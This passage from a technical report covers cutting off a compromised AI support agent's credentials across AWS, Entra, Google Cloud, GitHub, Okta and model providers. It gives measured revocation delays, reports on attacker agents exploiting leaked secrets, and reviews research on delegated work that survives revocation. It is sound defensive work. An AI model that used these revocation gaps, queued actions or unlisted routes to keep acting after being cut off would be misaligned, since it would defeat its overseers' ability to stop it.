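None of this helps with the support agent's customer database, because Microsoft offers no public way for other companies' services to receive its events. Insinuator also reports that Entra supports neither introspection nor the standard revocation request. After an administrator disables the agent, its last database token may work for up to 90 minutes unless the database refuses it. The database team can have the database refuse the token by blocking the agent's application identifier. The token also contains the manager's identifier, but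 blocking that would lock out the manager too.

### Google Cloud: service accounts and two kinds of key

On Google Cloud, a program usually acts through a service account. It gets access tokens either with a long-lived private key for the account or directly from the machine it runs on. The tokens normally last up to an hour, though a company can extend this to 12 hours. According to Google Cloud's guide to compromised credentials, nobody can revoke these tokens individually. Deleting the key doesn't end the tokens that came from it.

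Responders can stop the tokens by disabling the service account. Google Cloud's *Disable and enable service accounts* gives the steps, which require the Service Account Admin role:

1. Open the "Service accounts" page in the console and select the project.
2. Choose the account's name.
3. Under "Service account status", choose "Disable service account" and confirm.

Disabling a Google Cloud service account cuts off every program that uses it, but doesn't make its existing tokens expire any sooner. According to *Method*, Google Cloud's reference page for the disable command, those tokens work again if the account is re-enabled. Suppose a thief gets a one-hour token at 02:00. If a responder disables the account at 02:05 and restores it at 02:30, the thief can use the token for another half hour. Google's guide advises waiting at least 60 minutes before re-enabling the account, or longer if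 the company has extended its tokens' lifetimes.

Responders can instead apply a deny policy, which blocks the service account from sensitive actions without disabling it, so harmless functions can keep running while they investigate. They need the Deny Admin role for the whole organisation, which somebody has to arrange before an incident.

Google's usual sequence for replacing a service account's private key is to create a new key, install it wherever the old one was in use, disable the old key and then delete it. If a thief is using the old key, the team should disable the service account first and replace the key afterwards. Disabling a key requires the Service Account Key Admin role. Google Cloud's *Disable and enable service account keys* notes that the web console can't do it, so the responder needs to have the command-line tool or API access set up in advance. Anyone with the Service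 Account Token Creator role may be able to create tokens without a key, so the team also has to check who holds that role.

Responders revoke API keys, the plain strings that a program sends with its requests, separately from service accounts. Someone with the API Keys Admin role opens the "Credentials" page, selects the key and chooses "Rotate key" to create a replacement. The person must also choose "Delete the previous key", because the old key otherwise continues to work. Even a deleted key may work for up to about 23 minutes, based on Leon's tests in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*.

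### GitHub: revoking by user and by token type

In June 2026, GitHub (2026) gave large customers a way to revoke all of one user's credentials at once. It called this a "break-glass" feature, although it cuts off access rather than providing emergency access. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* describes a narrower control, added in August, that lets a responder revoke one type of credential, such as personal access tokens, for everyone or for a single user. If the support agent has its own GitHub account, the responder can delete its personal access tokens without removing its SSH keys.

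Enterprise owners, organisation administrators and members with the "Manage enterprise credentials" permission can use these controls, either on GitHub's website or through its API. They choose between two actions:

- Deauthorising a credential removes its access to the company through single sign-on. The credential still exists, so it may continue to work elsewhere, such as in the user's own repositories.
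- Deleting a credential ends it everywhere. For tokens and SSH keys, this bulk action is available only for managed accounts, which the company creates and controls.

According to GitHub's April 2026 documentation, companies that have neither managed accounts nor SAML single sign-on can't use either bulk action. They can instead set a policy that makes every user's personal access tokens expire.

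GitHub queues bulk revocations made through the API, so an accepted request may not have taken effect yet. It also warns that a responder who makes the request with a personal access token may lose that token. A script could therefore lose access before it runs its remaining steps.

These controls also miss a common type of agent, the GitHub App, which is an integration that has its own identity and uses installation access tokens. GitHub states that its bulk actions affect users' credentials but not these tokens. If the support agent were a GitHub App, an administrator would have to suspend or remove it in the list of installed apps.

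The support agent uses a personal access token, and deleting it at GitHub disables every copy. If the token belongs to a developer's account, the developer should delete only that token, because deleting all of the account's personal access tokens would also break the developer's other tools. Deleting the agent's token will also stop the nightly build, unless the company has already given the build its own token.

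### Okta: a kill switch with three steps

Okta sells a product for managing AI agents, and advertises a "kill switch" for it. Okta's support page explains that this is a manual procedure. An administrator has to disable three things:

1. the agent's record;
2. the application linked to it;
3. the authorization server associated with it.

Once all three are disabled, the agent cannot get new tokens. Existing tokens work until they expire, so in any incident an administrator also needs to revoke them as a fourth step. A service that never checks with the issuer will still accept a revoked token until it expires.

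The third step can affect other programs. If the company's website uses tokens from the same authorization server, disabling that server will stop customers from signing in. A company can avoid this by giving its agents a separate authorization server. It should also check that the administrator on duty has rights over all three items, since a person who can disable only the agent's record cannot complete the procedure.

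Suspicious behaviour does not yet trigger Okta's kill switch automatically. Okta plans to add this, but for now it tells customers who need a quick response to set up monitoring alerts and write down the manual steps.

### The model-provider key

None of the steps so far affects the support agent's model-provider key. Microsoft notes that an agent using an API key bypasses Entra entirely, and it bypasses the other platforms too when a separate company issues the key. If the company running the agent bought its model through AWS or Google Cloud, the agent might reach the model through its cloud role or service account, and blocking that role or account would cut off its access.

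The engineer who opened the account has to sign in to the provider's website, find the agent's key and delete it. They should also look for other keys nobody recognises, because someone with access to the account could have made one. If the engineer is unreachable and nobody else has administrator rights, the company can only ask the provider for help.

Without the key, the agent and its sub-agents cannot call the model to get their next steps. They may still finish steps the model has already returned, and the agent will continue as normal if its software can switch to a second provider.

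### Cutting off the support agent

Four people can do most of this work at the same time. The engineer deletes the model-provider key, the cloud team removes the agent from the AWS role's trust policy, an Entra administrator disables the agent's identity, and the database team withdraws the support manager's grant. The agent can then no longer get new credentials for the cloud or the database.

The cloud team then attaches AWSDenyAll to the role and revokes its sessions, and the database team blocks the agent's application identifier. If anyone is misusing the repository token, the head of development has it deleted at once. Otherwise, the head of development waits until the nightly build has its own token. A few minutes after first revoking the role's sessions, the cloud team revokes them again and checks for access keys and other roles that the agent may have used.

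The table lists what can still work after each action if responders do nothing else.

| Action | Permission or role needed | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| AWS: remove the agent from the role's trust policy | UpdateAssumeRolePolicy | Current sessions, until they expire |
| AWS: revoke active sessions | PutRolePolicy | Sessions started more than about 30 seconds later, sessions under a second role, long-term access keys |
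| AWS: attach AWSDenyAll to the role | AttachRolePolicy | Sessions under a second role, long-term access keys |
| Entra: disable one agent | Agent ID Administrator, or the agent's sponsor | Tokens already issued, the blueprint's credential, other agents from the same blueprint |
| Entra: disable a blueprint | Agent ID Administrator | Tokens already issued, agents from other blueprints |
| Entra: block all agents by policy | Conditional Access Administrator | Tokens already issued, API keys, older agents without agent identities |
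| Entra: deactivate an ordinary application | Cloud Application Administrator | Tokens already issued |
| Google Cloud: disable a service account | Service Account Admin | API keys; unexpired tokens work again if somebody re-enables the account too soon |
| Google Cloud: delete a service-account key | Service Account Key Admin | Tokens already obtained with the key, the account's other keys |
| Google Cloud: delete an API key | API Keys Admin | The deleted key itself for some minutes, all other credentials |
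| GitHub: deauthorise one type of credential | Enterprise owner, organisation administrator, or "Manage enterprise credentials" | The credential itself outside the company, other types, GitHub App installation tokens |
| GitHub: delete one type of credential | The same, for managed accounts | Other types, GitHub App installation tokens |
| Okta: complete all three kill-switch steps | Administrator rights over all three items | Tokens already issued, unless somebody revokes them separately |
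| Model provider: delete the key | Administrator of the provider account | Other keys on the account, and all the agent's access to other systems |

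## How much an agent can do before revocation takes effect

By the time a responder presses "revoke", the agent has already been working for as long as it took someone to notice the problem and decide what to do. It then continues until the last service rejects its requests. The number of actions it can take in all is

possible actions = request rate × total delay

The table splits the total delay into four parts. The first three times are invented, and the fourth is typical of an older kind of Google key.

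| Part of the delay | When it ends | Example | Requests at ten a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An alert reaches a responder | 20 minutes | 12,000 |
| Decision | Someone with authority decides to cut off access | 10 minutes | 6,000 |
| Issuing the order | A responder submits the revocation | 5 minutes | 3,000 |
| Revocation window | The service accepts its last request | 16 minutes | 9,600 |
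| Total | | 51 minutes | 30,600 |

Even with instant revocation, the agent in this example would make 21,000 requests. If an automatic trigger detected the problem within a minute and the service began rejecting the agent's requests within another four seconds, the total would fall to 640. Detection can also take far longer than 20 minutes. At WorkOS, an employee noticed unusual activity five days after the AI agent's first access.

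### Deleted Google keys that still work

When a customer deletes an API key, Google's console displays a message that the key can no longer make requests. Leon, writing for Aikido Security in 2026, tested this in ten trials over two days. In each trial, Leon created a key, deleted it and then sent three to five requests a second until several minutes had passed without a valid response.

The revocation window ranged from nearly 8 minutes to nearly 23, with a median of about 16. Access faded unevenly because a deletion reaches some of Google's servers much later than others. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.

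Success rates also varied by location. In five further trials, Leon sent requests from three Google Cloud regions at once, using the same deleted key. In the first minute of one trial, 82% of requests from the eastern United States succeeded, against 60% from western Europe and 32% from South-East Asia. Over the whole window, the median success rate was 22% from Asia and about 49% from each of the other two regions. The cause is hard to establish from outside Google, since a machine in Singapore does not necessarily contact servers in Singapore. A key that fails from the responders' own office may therefore still work from somewhere else.

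Ten trials show that the delay can exceed 20 minutes, but they are too few to establish the longest possible delay. Leon kept the request rate low to avoid burdening Google's systems, so an attacker who sent requests faster might find a server that still accepted the key even later. A spot check a few weeks afterwards helped rule out a temporary network fault.

Keys for Google's mapping and data-analysis services had the same delay as keys for its Gemini models. Other types of credential stopped working much sooner. Newer Gemini keys took about a minute and service-account keys about five seconds, so Google can evidently revoke some credentials quickly, even at its size.

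Google closed Leon's report as "won't fix". Leon understands Google to consider the delay a known property of the system, not a security problem. That position would be easier to accept if customers knew about the delay. Google documents a similar delay for permission changes but not for API keys, and the console shows responders a message that revocation is complete.

Leon found no way to speed up a deletion and advises responders to allow 30 minutes for it while watching the key's traffic in the console. A company can do more before an incident by moving its agents to credentials that Google revokes faster. But the five-second revocation time for a service-account key applies only to the key, not to tokens already obtained with it.

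### Shorter delays on AWS, and containment from above

Leon cites earlier research by Eduard Agavriloae that found a delay of about four seconds on AWS. A small comparison, *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers*, gives about four seconds for AWS, five for Google Cloud, seven for Alibaba Cloud and 14 for Microsoft Azure. These figures come from a handful of runs, and network delays may have affected them. The tests also used different actions, such as disabling a user on Azure and adding a denial policy on AWS, so the figures are not a fair ranking of the providers.

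In four seconds, the support agent can make a few dozen more requests. The delay is more serious when the compromised identity has administrator rights, because it can change the same account settings that responders use to contain it.

Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* reports a test of nearly a dozen ways to contain such an identity on AWS. The standard steps inside the account, including those AWS recommends, did not reliably contain the identity, but a service control policy did. An AWS organisation, a group of accounts under common management, applies these policies to its accounts, and even an administrator of one of those accounts cannot remove them. Sonrai has an interest in this result because it sells a product that relies on service control policies, but the policies are a standard part of AWS and a company can use them without the product.

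If the support agent's cloud role cannot change permissions, revoking its sessions from inside the account should be enough. If it can, or if nobody is sure, an administrator of the whole organisation should attach a policy that denies every action to that role before the sessions are revoked. The company needs to write this policy in advance and make sure somebody on duty has permission to attach it.

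An AWS account outside an organisation cannot have a service control policy, and these policies do not restrict identities in an organisation's management account. Companies should therefore avoid running agents in the management account.

### Turning the delay into a number of requests

The next table applies the formula to the revocation window alone, for an agent that makes ten requests a second.

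| Revocation window | Example | Most requests after the order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | A permission change on AWS | 40 |
| 5 seconds | A deleted Google service-account key | 50 |
| 1 minute | A deleted Gemini key of the newer type | 600 |
| 16 minutes | A deleted Google API key, median | 9,600 |
| 23 minutes | A deleted Google API key, longest | 13,800 |
| 1 hour | A new self-contained token that services check offline | 36,000 |

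These are upper bounds, because the formula assumes that the agent never pauses and that every request succeeds. Many requests made with a deleted Google key fail. If 49% of them succeeded over 16 minutes, the agent would complete about 4,700 requests, and at 22% it would complete about 2,100. The token in the last row may also be partway through its lifetime. If it was 30 minutes old when the responder blocked renewals, the upper bound is 18,000 requests.

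Agents also spend time waiting for the language model or for other systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face averaged 320 actions an hour on their busiest day, or about one every 11 seconds, and most of those actions failed. Not every successful request is harmful, since an agent may read the same record 20 times.

The bound holds only if the request rate in the formula is the highest rate that the credential allows. A thief with a copy of the database token could exceed the support agent's usual rate and send 100 requests a second from several machines. The two sub-agents also send requests. If the database limited each credential to ten requests a second, counting all copies together, the figures in the table would be maximums for that credential.

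The number of requests is also a poor measure of harm, because one request may return a single customer's address while another starts an export of the whole database. The company should calculate the bound separately for each kind of action, beginning with those it cannot reverse.

### A simulation of four ways to revoke access

Faster revocation shortens the last part of the delay, but the number of possible requests still grows with the agent's speed. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, published in March 2026, Parakhin compares three methods that have this weakness with one that does not:

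- immediate notice, in which the issuer tells each agent that it has revoked the credential;
- periodic checks, in which the agent asks at set intervals whether its credential is still valid;
- expiry, in which the credential works until its lifetime ends;
- an operation limit, in which the credential stops working after a fixed number of operations and the agent has to ask for a new one.

The simulation divides time into steps called ticks, which can stand for any length of time. It runs each method ten times in each of three invented cases, for 120 runs in total.

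In the banking case, ten payment agents pass authority down through three levels, and the issuer revokes it at tick 100. In the sales case, one agent performs 100 operations per tick and the issuer revokes its credential at the start. In the anomaly case, an agent suddenly speeds up to 12 operations per tick, and monitoring software revokes its access automatically. The table gives the average number of unauthorised operations.

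| Method | Banking | Sales | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | 14.9 | 500 | 108 |
| Periodic checks | 35.3 | 2,400 | 10.8 |
| Expiry | 29.9 | 6,000 | 2,950.8 |
| Operation limit | 32.3 | 50 | 16.0 |

Parakhin emphasises the sales case, in which the operation limit allowed 120 times fewer unauthorised operations than token expiry. That result follows from the settings. The agent performed 100 operations per tick for the 60 ticks its token lasted, or 6,000 in total, while the operation limit was 50. With a token lifetime of five ticks and an operation limit of 500, both methods would have allowed 500 operations. The simulation confirms that the formulas work as intended, but it does not measure how real systems behave.

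The settings also affect the other two cases. In the anomaly case, tokens lasted 3,000 ticks but each run lasted only 300, so expiry could never take effect. Expiry did well in the banking case partly because the tokens had only 20 of their 120 ticks left when the revocation came.

Periodic checks outperformed immediate notice in the anomaly case because the notice took ten ticks to arrive, while the agent's next check came about two ticks after the revocation. Parakhin accepts that no ranking of the four methods holds in every case.

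The simulation also assumes an issuer that always has the correct records and never loses contact with the agents. It includes at most ten agents, far fewer than a large company might run, and none of them deliberately chooses its most damaging operations. Parakhin acknowledges these limits and leaves tests with more than 100 agents to later work.

### Limiting the number of operations

The argument for operation limits does not depend on the simulation. Suppose each of the support agent's database credentials allows 50 requests. After a responder tells the authorization server to refuse renewals, the agent can make at most 50 more requests, no matter how fast it sends them.

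A limit on operations works only if the database or the credential broker does the counting. In Parakhin's simulation, each agent tracks its own remaining operations, which wouldn't stop a thief or an agent that ignores its limit. A single count must also cover all copies of a credential. If five database servers each kept a separate count, a thief could make 250 requests with a credential meant for 50.

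The limit also applies to each credential separately. If the support agent and its two sub-agents each have a database credential limited to 50 requests, they can make 150 requests in total.

An operation limit does not cap the total number of requests an agent can make before revocation is ordered, because until then the authorization server keeps issuing new credentials, each good for another 50 requests. In the 51-minute example, a limit of 50 would reduce the total from 30,600 requests to 21,050, because the first 35 minutes would be unaffected. Frequent renewals may help with detection, though, since the authorization server would receive a sudden increase in requests for new credentials.

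For slow agents, a time limit can be stricter than an operation limit. The booking agent in the Synergetic Solutions exercise made about three changes a minute. It would take nearly 17 minutes to reach a 50-operation limit, but a five-minute token would stop it after about 15 changes. A credential with both limits stops working when it reaches either one, so it restricts both fast and slow agents.

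How much renewal slows legitimate work depends on how often the agent has to renew. Parakhin estimates this overhead by dividing the time a renewal takes, in ticks, by the number of operations allowed. The table applies the same idea to the support agent, assuming it works all day and each renewal takes a tenth of a second.

| Operations per credential | Renewals a day | Added waiting time | Most requests after renewals stop |
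|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86,400 | 10% | 10 |
| 50 | 17,280 | 2% | 50 |
| 500 | 1,728 | 0.2% | 500 |

A wait of 2% would hardly bother customers. The load on the authorization server is a bigger concern. A thousand such agents with a limit of 50 would make 200 renewal requests a second, compared with 10,000 checks a second if the server checked every request, or about three renewals a second if each agent renewed a five-minute token only when it expired. The agents would also stop within about five seconds if the authorization server went down.

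A limit can also interrupt a task halfway. If a refund takes three requests and the agent has only two left, it may record the refund without paying it. Before starting such a task, the agent's software should check how many requests remain and renew first if there are too few.

Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten requests a second should not hold credentials limited only by time. The simulation does not establish that threshold, and a slower agent with access to payments may need an operation limit more than a fast one that only searches old tickets. The company could allow the support agent 50 record lookups per credential but only one refund, and require a person's approval for any export. With a single limit of 50 operations, an attacker could use them all on the most harmful actions available.

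Limits on an agent's access do not remove data it has already read. Parakhin notes that an agent that has read 50 records still has them in its context after losing its credential.

### How quickly attackers' agents use exposed secrets

Two Microsoft reports from autumn 2026 show how little time responders can have. The first, *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (21 October 2026), concerns Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state. The group had obtained credentials for a backup application made by ConnectWise, which supplies software to companies that manage other businesses' computers. Many customers had already given the application access to their Microsoft 365 data, so the group's agents could use that access without anyone signing in.

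*China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026) reports that the agents made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute and tried to enter more than 2,250 customers' tenants. At that rate, one attempt on each tenant takes less than 50 seconds. Microsoft did not disclose how many attempts gave access. The security company Huntress counted more than 300 tenants where sign-ins appeared to succeed, but cautioned that some of those tenants did not have the application installed.

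In some tenants, the agents added their own credentials to existing applications. Burke quotes Microsoft's warning that such changes can remain after the original application is repaired. In these cases, revoking the stolen credential quickly limits only part of the harm.

Microsoft's second report, on the GitHub searches for application secrets, followed on 5 November. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) notes that the victims' credentials were exposed but still valid. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in one case an agent stole data five minutes after starting its search. The data came from Azure Key Vault, where companies store secrets.

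Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes an agent whose requests to Key Vault sometimes failed because they used the wrong version of the interface. About 28 seconds later, it succeeded with the right version. GitGuardian sponsored the article, but the timings come from Microsoft. According to an FBI alert cited in the article, some intrusions using ARTEX went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

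The five-minute attack may have been unusually fast, and the others could have taken much longer. But the method is spreading, and by 25 November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used the framework.

If a company were alerted to its leaked secret when the agent began its search, it would have five minutes to decide what to do, order the revocation and wait for it to take effect. For an older Google API key, even the shortest revocation window that Leon measured would be too long. For a service-account key, nearly all of the five minutes would be left for the other steps, but that still would not be enough if a person had to read an email and find the key's owner.

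*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes a standard under which every leaked credential would be "dead, or dying, within sixty seconds of being found". In practice, software would have to revoke the credential without waiting for a person. The case for automatic revocation is strong when a secret appears in public code, because anyone may already have copied it. The risk is that revocation breaks other programs that use the same secret.

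Microsoft's case is timed from when the attacker's agent began searching, but the secret must have been public before that. Many leaked secrets remain valid for years, so a company that regularly searches its own public code may have months to find one before an attacker does. If the company finds it first, revoking it takes the same few clicks, and a 23-minute window would probably do no harm.

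## Stopping delegated and already scheduled work

Once every service rejects the support agent's credentials, the agent can do nothing more itself. Work it started earlier may still continue, because the agent handed it to other programs, which run it with their own credentials.

Suppose the refund sub-agent schedules a $240 refund at 16:40, to be paid at 23:00. At 21:00 responders cancel the support agent's task, revoke its credentials and stop its process, and all three steps succeed. At 23:00 the payment system takes the refund from its queue and pays it without checking whether the agent that requested it still has access.

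### What can outlive a revoked credential

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what can keep an agent's authority in effect after its credentials are gone. The table gives examples for the support agent.

| What remains | Example | Why it continues | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived token | The refund sub-agent's own 15-minute token | It is a separate credential from the one that responders revoked | The issuer revokes it, or it expires |
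| Sub-agent | The ticket-search sub-agent, running on another machine | Its process does not depend on the support agent's | Someone halts it and services refuse its requests |
| Queue entry | The $240 refund | The queue accepted it before the revocation | The payment system checks again before paying |
| Timer | A nightly job that retries failed refunds | The schedule starts new work every night | Someone disables the schedule and finds the work it has already started |
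| Callback | A message from the payment system that starts a follow-up task when a refund completes | An outside event triggers it | The company rejects the message |
| Reservation | $240 that the payment provider has set aside | It exists only in the provider's records | The provider releases the money |
| Accepted operation | A bank transfer already on its way | It needs no further permission | Often nothing, so somebody has to reverse it |

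Timers need particular care because they keep creating work. If responders delete tonight's retry but leave the schedule in place, another retry will start tomorrow.

Services that act in two stages can also surprise responders. A payment provider may check the agent's token when it prepares a refund, then complete the refund later without checking again, so revoking the token between the two stages does not stop the refund.

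### Cancelling a task is only a request

Agents often hand over work as tasks, each with a recorded state such as "running" or "cancelled". The Model Context Protocol supports this between agents and tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) between agents, including those at different companies.

Under both MCP and A2A, cancelling a task is a request. According to Zhu and Wang, MCP's specification treats cancellation as a change to the task's recorded state, which may take effect in the rest of the system later. A2A specifies only an attempt to cancel. A reply of "cancelled" therefore means that the other side accepted or attempted the cancellation, but the task and any sub-tasks may still be running.

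The protocols could hardly promise more, since no message can call back an email that a remote agent has already sent. What a cancellation achieves depends on how far the task has got:

- If nobody has accepted the task, the agent can usually drop it.
- If the other side has accepted it, a queue may already hold part of the work.
- If it is running, it may have passed credentials to other agents.
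- If it is about to finish, the cancellation may arrive at the same moment as the final action, and either could take effect first.

Khan found in *Stop Means Stop* (July 2026) that the cancel and timeout controls in the software frameworks companies use to build agents do not reliably prevent an agent's actions from taking effect.

Responders should still send the cancellation, because it is quick and may work. They should then look for evidence at the service where the action would take effect, such as the payment system's list of pending refunds.

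### A queued message and a shared worker

It is tempting to conclude that an agent's work has ended once its task is cancelled, its token no longer works and its process is gone. Zhu and Wang give a counterexample, in which two separate authorities have each approved the same worker program. In the support agent's case, the worker could be the program that pays refunds. It serves the support agent under the support manager's approval and the finance department under finance's own approval. Events then run as follows:

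1. The refund sub-agent puts a message in the worker's queue, and the payment provider reserves $240.
2. The task endpoint confirms the cancellation.
3. The authorization server revokes the agent's token.
4. The agent's process exits.
5. The worker reads the message and turns the reservation into a payment.

The reports from steps 2, 3 and 4 are true, but none of them covers the queue, which accepted the message before those steps.

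A remedy has to stop everything that depends on the support manager's approval and leave finance's refunds running. Deleting the worker would stop the $240 refund, but also every refund that finance has validly approved. Leaving the worker alone would let the $240 refund through. Relabelling that refund as finance's work wouldn't help, because the support agent's authority would still have caused the payment, now under finance's name.

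### Zhu and Wang's remedy

Their protocol follows one approval through every system it has reached. For the support agent, it would work like this:

1. **Retire the original approval.** A central record marks the current version of the support manager's approval as retired. From then on, nobody can use it to issue a token, start a sub-agent or widen a permission. At the same moment, the record freezes a list of the services that the agent's work could reach and a list of the messages it has sent to them. Work already under way continues for now.
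2. **Find the work that depends on it.** Each piece of work carries a record of which approvals would be sufficient for it and which one it is actually using. The $240 refund is using the support manager's approval, so it is on the list to stop. Finance's refunds are not.
3. **Put a barrier at each service that can act.** The payment system starts to refuse anything that relies on the retired approval. It checks at the last point at which it can still refuse, so it rejects the refund at 23:00 even though it accepted the request at 16:40. If another refund got through before the barrier was in place, the payment system issues a receipt for it so that responders know about it.
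4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message between systems has a unique number and must have exactly one ending. Either the recipient accepted it as work that somebody is tracking, or a barrier rejected it, or an enforced deadline passed. Without this step, the sub-agent's machine could report an empty outbox and the payment system an empty inbox while a refund request was on its way between them.
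5. **Move work that someone else has authorised.** If finance's approval is sufficient for the $240 refund by itself, the refund can continue under that approval. The system has to check finance's approval afresh and make the switch in a single step, without changing the amount or the recipient. If the refund needed both approvals, it has to stop.
6. **Report the outcome.** The result is "finished", "not finished" or "unknown".

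The outcome is "finished", "not finished" or "unknown", which Zhu and Wang call quiescent, not quiescent and indeterminate. "Finished" requires a barrier at every listed service and an ending for every piece of work and every message. One refund known to be live makes the result "not finished", even if other evidence is missing. If nobody has found live work but a service has not responded, or two records conflict, the result is "unknown", and waiting longer does not turn it into "finished".

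"Finished" means only that the retired approval can't cause any new action. Retiring an approval doesn't reverse refunds the payment system has already paid or remove customers' records an agent has already read.

### What the tests showed

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with a worker process that had already scheduled an action. In each run below, the controller sent the worker a cancellation request, and the worker acknowledged it but still presented the action to the service.

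| What the controller did besides cancelling | Runs | Did the late action take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | Yes, in both |
| Retired the approval | 1 | Yes |
| Retired the approval and put up the barrier | 2 | No |
| The same, then restarted the system that held the records | 1 | No |
| The same, with a second process that had read the records beforehand | 1 | No |

The barrier made the difference. Retiring the approval alone prevented new delegation but did not stop an action that the worker had already scheduled.

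These runs were among 17 cases, all of which ended as Zhu and Wang had predicted. The result was "unknown" when a service was opaque or lacked a barrier, and "not finished" when a message was still in transit. A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results. It also rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide a mistake, even though they had recalculated the digital fingerprints to match.

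The tests all ran locally, with no network requests or real payments. The "services" were labels in the researchers' own software, so the tests support the protocol's logic but don't show that a real payment provider could carry it out.

The protocol's guarantee also depends on having a list of every route by which the agent's work could take effect. If the payment provider is on the list but cannot supply a barrier or reliable records, the result is "unknown", and the company at least knows where to look. A route missing from the list is worse. Suppose a developer wrote a script that pays refunds from a spreadsheet, and the refund sub-agent has added a row to that spreadsheet. If nobody listed the script, the protocol could report "finished" an hour before the script pays. Zhu and Wang's proof explicitly excludes unlisted routes.

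A complete list is harder to write when an agent chooses its tools at run time. The company can send all the agent's requests through the broker and block direct connections, so that the broker's settings serve as the list. The second step needs information that many queues may lack. If the payment queue stores only an amount and an account number, nobody can tell which approval each refund relies on. The company could fix this now by adding the requesting agent's identifier to every queued refund.

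### Tokens made without the issuer

Some tokens let their holder make a narrower token without contacting the issuer. The support agent could add the limits "refunds only, at most $300, until 21:05" to its own token, sign the addition and give the result to the refund sub-agent. The sub-agent could add further limits and pass the token on. The payment system checks each signature in the chain, back to the issuer's, and enforces every limit.

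Creating new tokens without contacting the issuer is quick and works when the issuer is offline, but it leaves the issuer with no record of them. South notes that if a user revokes the first agent's access, there is no clear way to pass that revocation down the chain immediately. If the payment system checked the first token with the issuer, every token in the chain would fail, but the check would no longer be offline. Pushed security events can report the revocation faster, but only to services the sender has already identified.

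Proposals make different trade-offs. *AGENTCAP* (2026) gives up offline checking. Its verifier starts at the newest token, checks every link for revocation and never relies on an earlier finding that a link was valid. Subramanian and Sengupta point out that when responders can revoke any branch, each check takes longer as the chain gets deeper. If each lookup took 20 milliseconds, a chain of three links would add 60 milliseconds to every request.

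*AGENTCAP* also compares each token's limits with a snapshot of the parent's limits taken at delegation. If responders later narrow the support agent's permissions without revoking its token, the sub-agent would apparently keep the wider permissions. Responders should instead withdraw the delegation and create a narrower one.

*AIP* (2026), a protocol for delegation under MCP and A2A, recommends tokens that last less than an hour over a system for revoking them. A sub-agent's token typically lasts minutes, a chain may have three delegations by default, and no token can outlast its parent. If the support agent's token expires at 21:30, every token derived from it will have expired by then, including any that nobody knows about. Responders therefore know when access will end without having to search for tokens, but expiry does not stop refunds that a sub-agent has already queued. South prefers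 limits on the number of operations for fast agents.

A platform that creates all the sub-agents itself can record which agent created which. *xChk* (2026) describes a production system in which deleting a parent agent also revokes all its descendants and their API keys. This works because the platform issued the keys and has a record of each one. The platform cannot find tokens that an agent made offline, and it can revoke more than intended when agents share a helper.

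### VERA: which agents should lose access

Suppose the quality team has a review agent that also uses the ticket-search sub-agent, and the refund sub-agent has delegated a check on customers' bank details to an agent at the payment company. When responders withdraw the support agent's delegations, they have to decide which of these agents should stop.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the answer precisely. Think of all the delegations as a map *G*, with arrows from each agent to the agents it has authorised. Let reach(*G*) be the set of agents that can trace their authority back to a trusted starting point, such as the support manager's approval. If responders withdraw one delegation *e*, the agents that should lose access are

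*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

These are the agents that had a valid route before the withdrawal and have none after it. If the support agent's delegation to the ticket-search sub-agent is withdrawn, no agent loses all access, because the sub-agent still has a route through the review agent. If the delegation to the refund sub-agent is withdrawn, both that sub-agent and the payment company's agent lose all access.

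Simpler methods each get one of these cases wrong. Cutting off everything below a withdrawn delegation would stop ticket search and break the quality team's work. The company would miss the agent at the payment company if it cut off only the agents in its own records.

When responders withdraw several delegations at once, software that considers each withdrawal separately can leave an agent running. For example, if they withdraw both the support agent's and the review agent's delegations to ticket search, the software finds each time that the other route still exists. It therefore stops nothing, and ticket search continues with no valid authority. The software has to remove both arrows from the map before it works out which agents can still reach a starting point. In random test maps, calculating the withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

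Liu and colleagues also replayed 1,960 withdrawals from workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for agent software. Most of the 25 test setups concerned customer support, and 13 had an agent with more than one source of authority. Cutting off everything below the withdrawn delegation gave the right answer only 35.7% of the time. Using only one organisation's records gave the right answer 49% of the time, and missed at least one party in all 880 cases where the effects crossed into another organisation.

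VERA was right every time because its own formula defined the right answer. The useful finding is how often the simpler methods differ from it. The researchers designed these workflows, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. They also examined 28 applications by other developers and found at least one step with several predecessors in 31 of 47 workflow maps. Shared steps therefore seem common, but the maps show only the order of the software's steps, not who authorised whom.

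The calculation takes about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents. Another organisation can check the signed result in about half a second without contacting a central server, and it does this once per revocation, not on every request.

VERA assumes that one valid route is enough. If company policy requires two approvals for a refund, losing either should stop the refund, so the formula would need to change. VERA also leaves the delivery of revocations to other systems, so a service that never receives the revocation will continue to accept the agent.

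Preserving a shared agent can be the wrong choice. If a malicious ticket misled the support agent, the ticket-search sub-agent has probably read the same ticket. The quality team's approval is still valid, but the sub-agent may no longer be safe to use. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking everything an agent holds is appropriate when, for example, somebody has stolen its key. Responders should use the formula to find out which agents still have authority, then decide separately whether to trust them.

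### Receiving a revocation is not enforcing it

Delivery, which VERA leaves out, is the subject of a second paper by two of its authors. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages:

- The issuer records it.
- The sender queues a message about it.
- The recipient acknowledges the message.
- The recipient stores it.
- Every gateway between the agents and their tools enforces it and confirms this.
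- No forbidden action takes effect during a set period afterwards.

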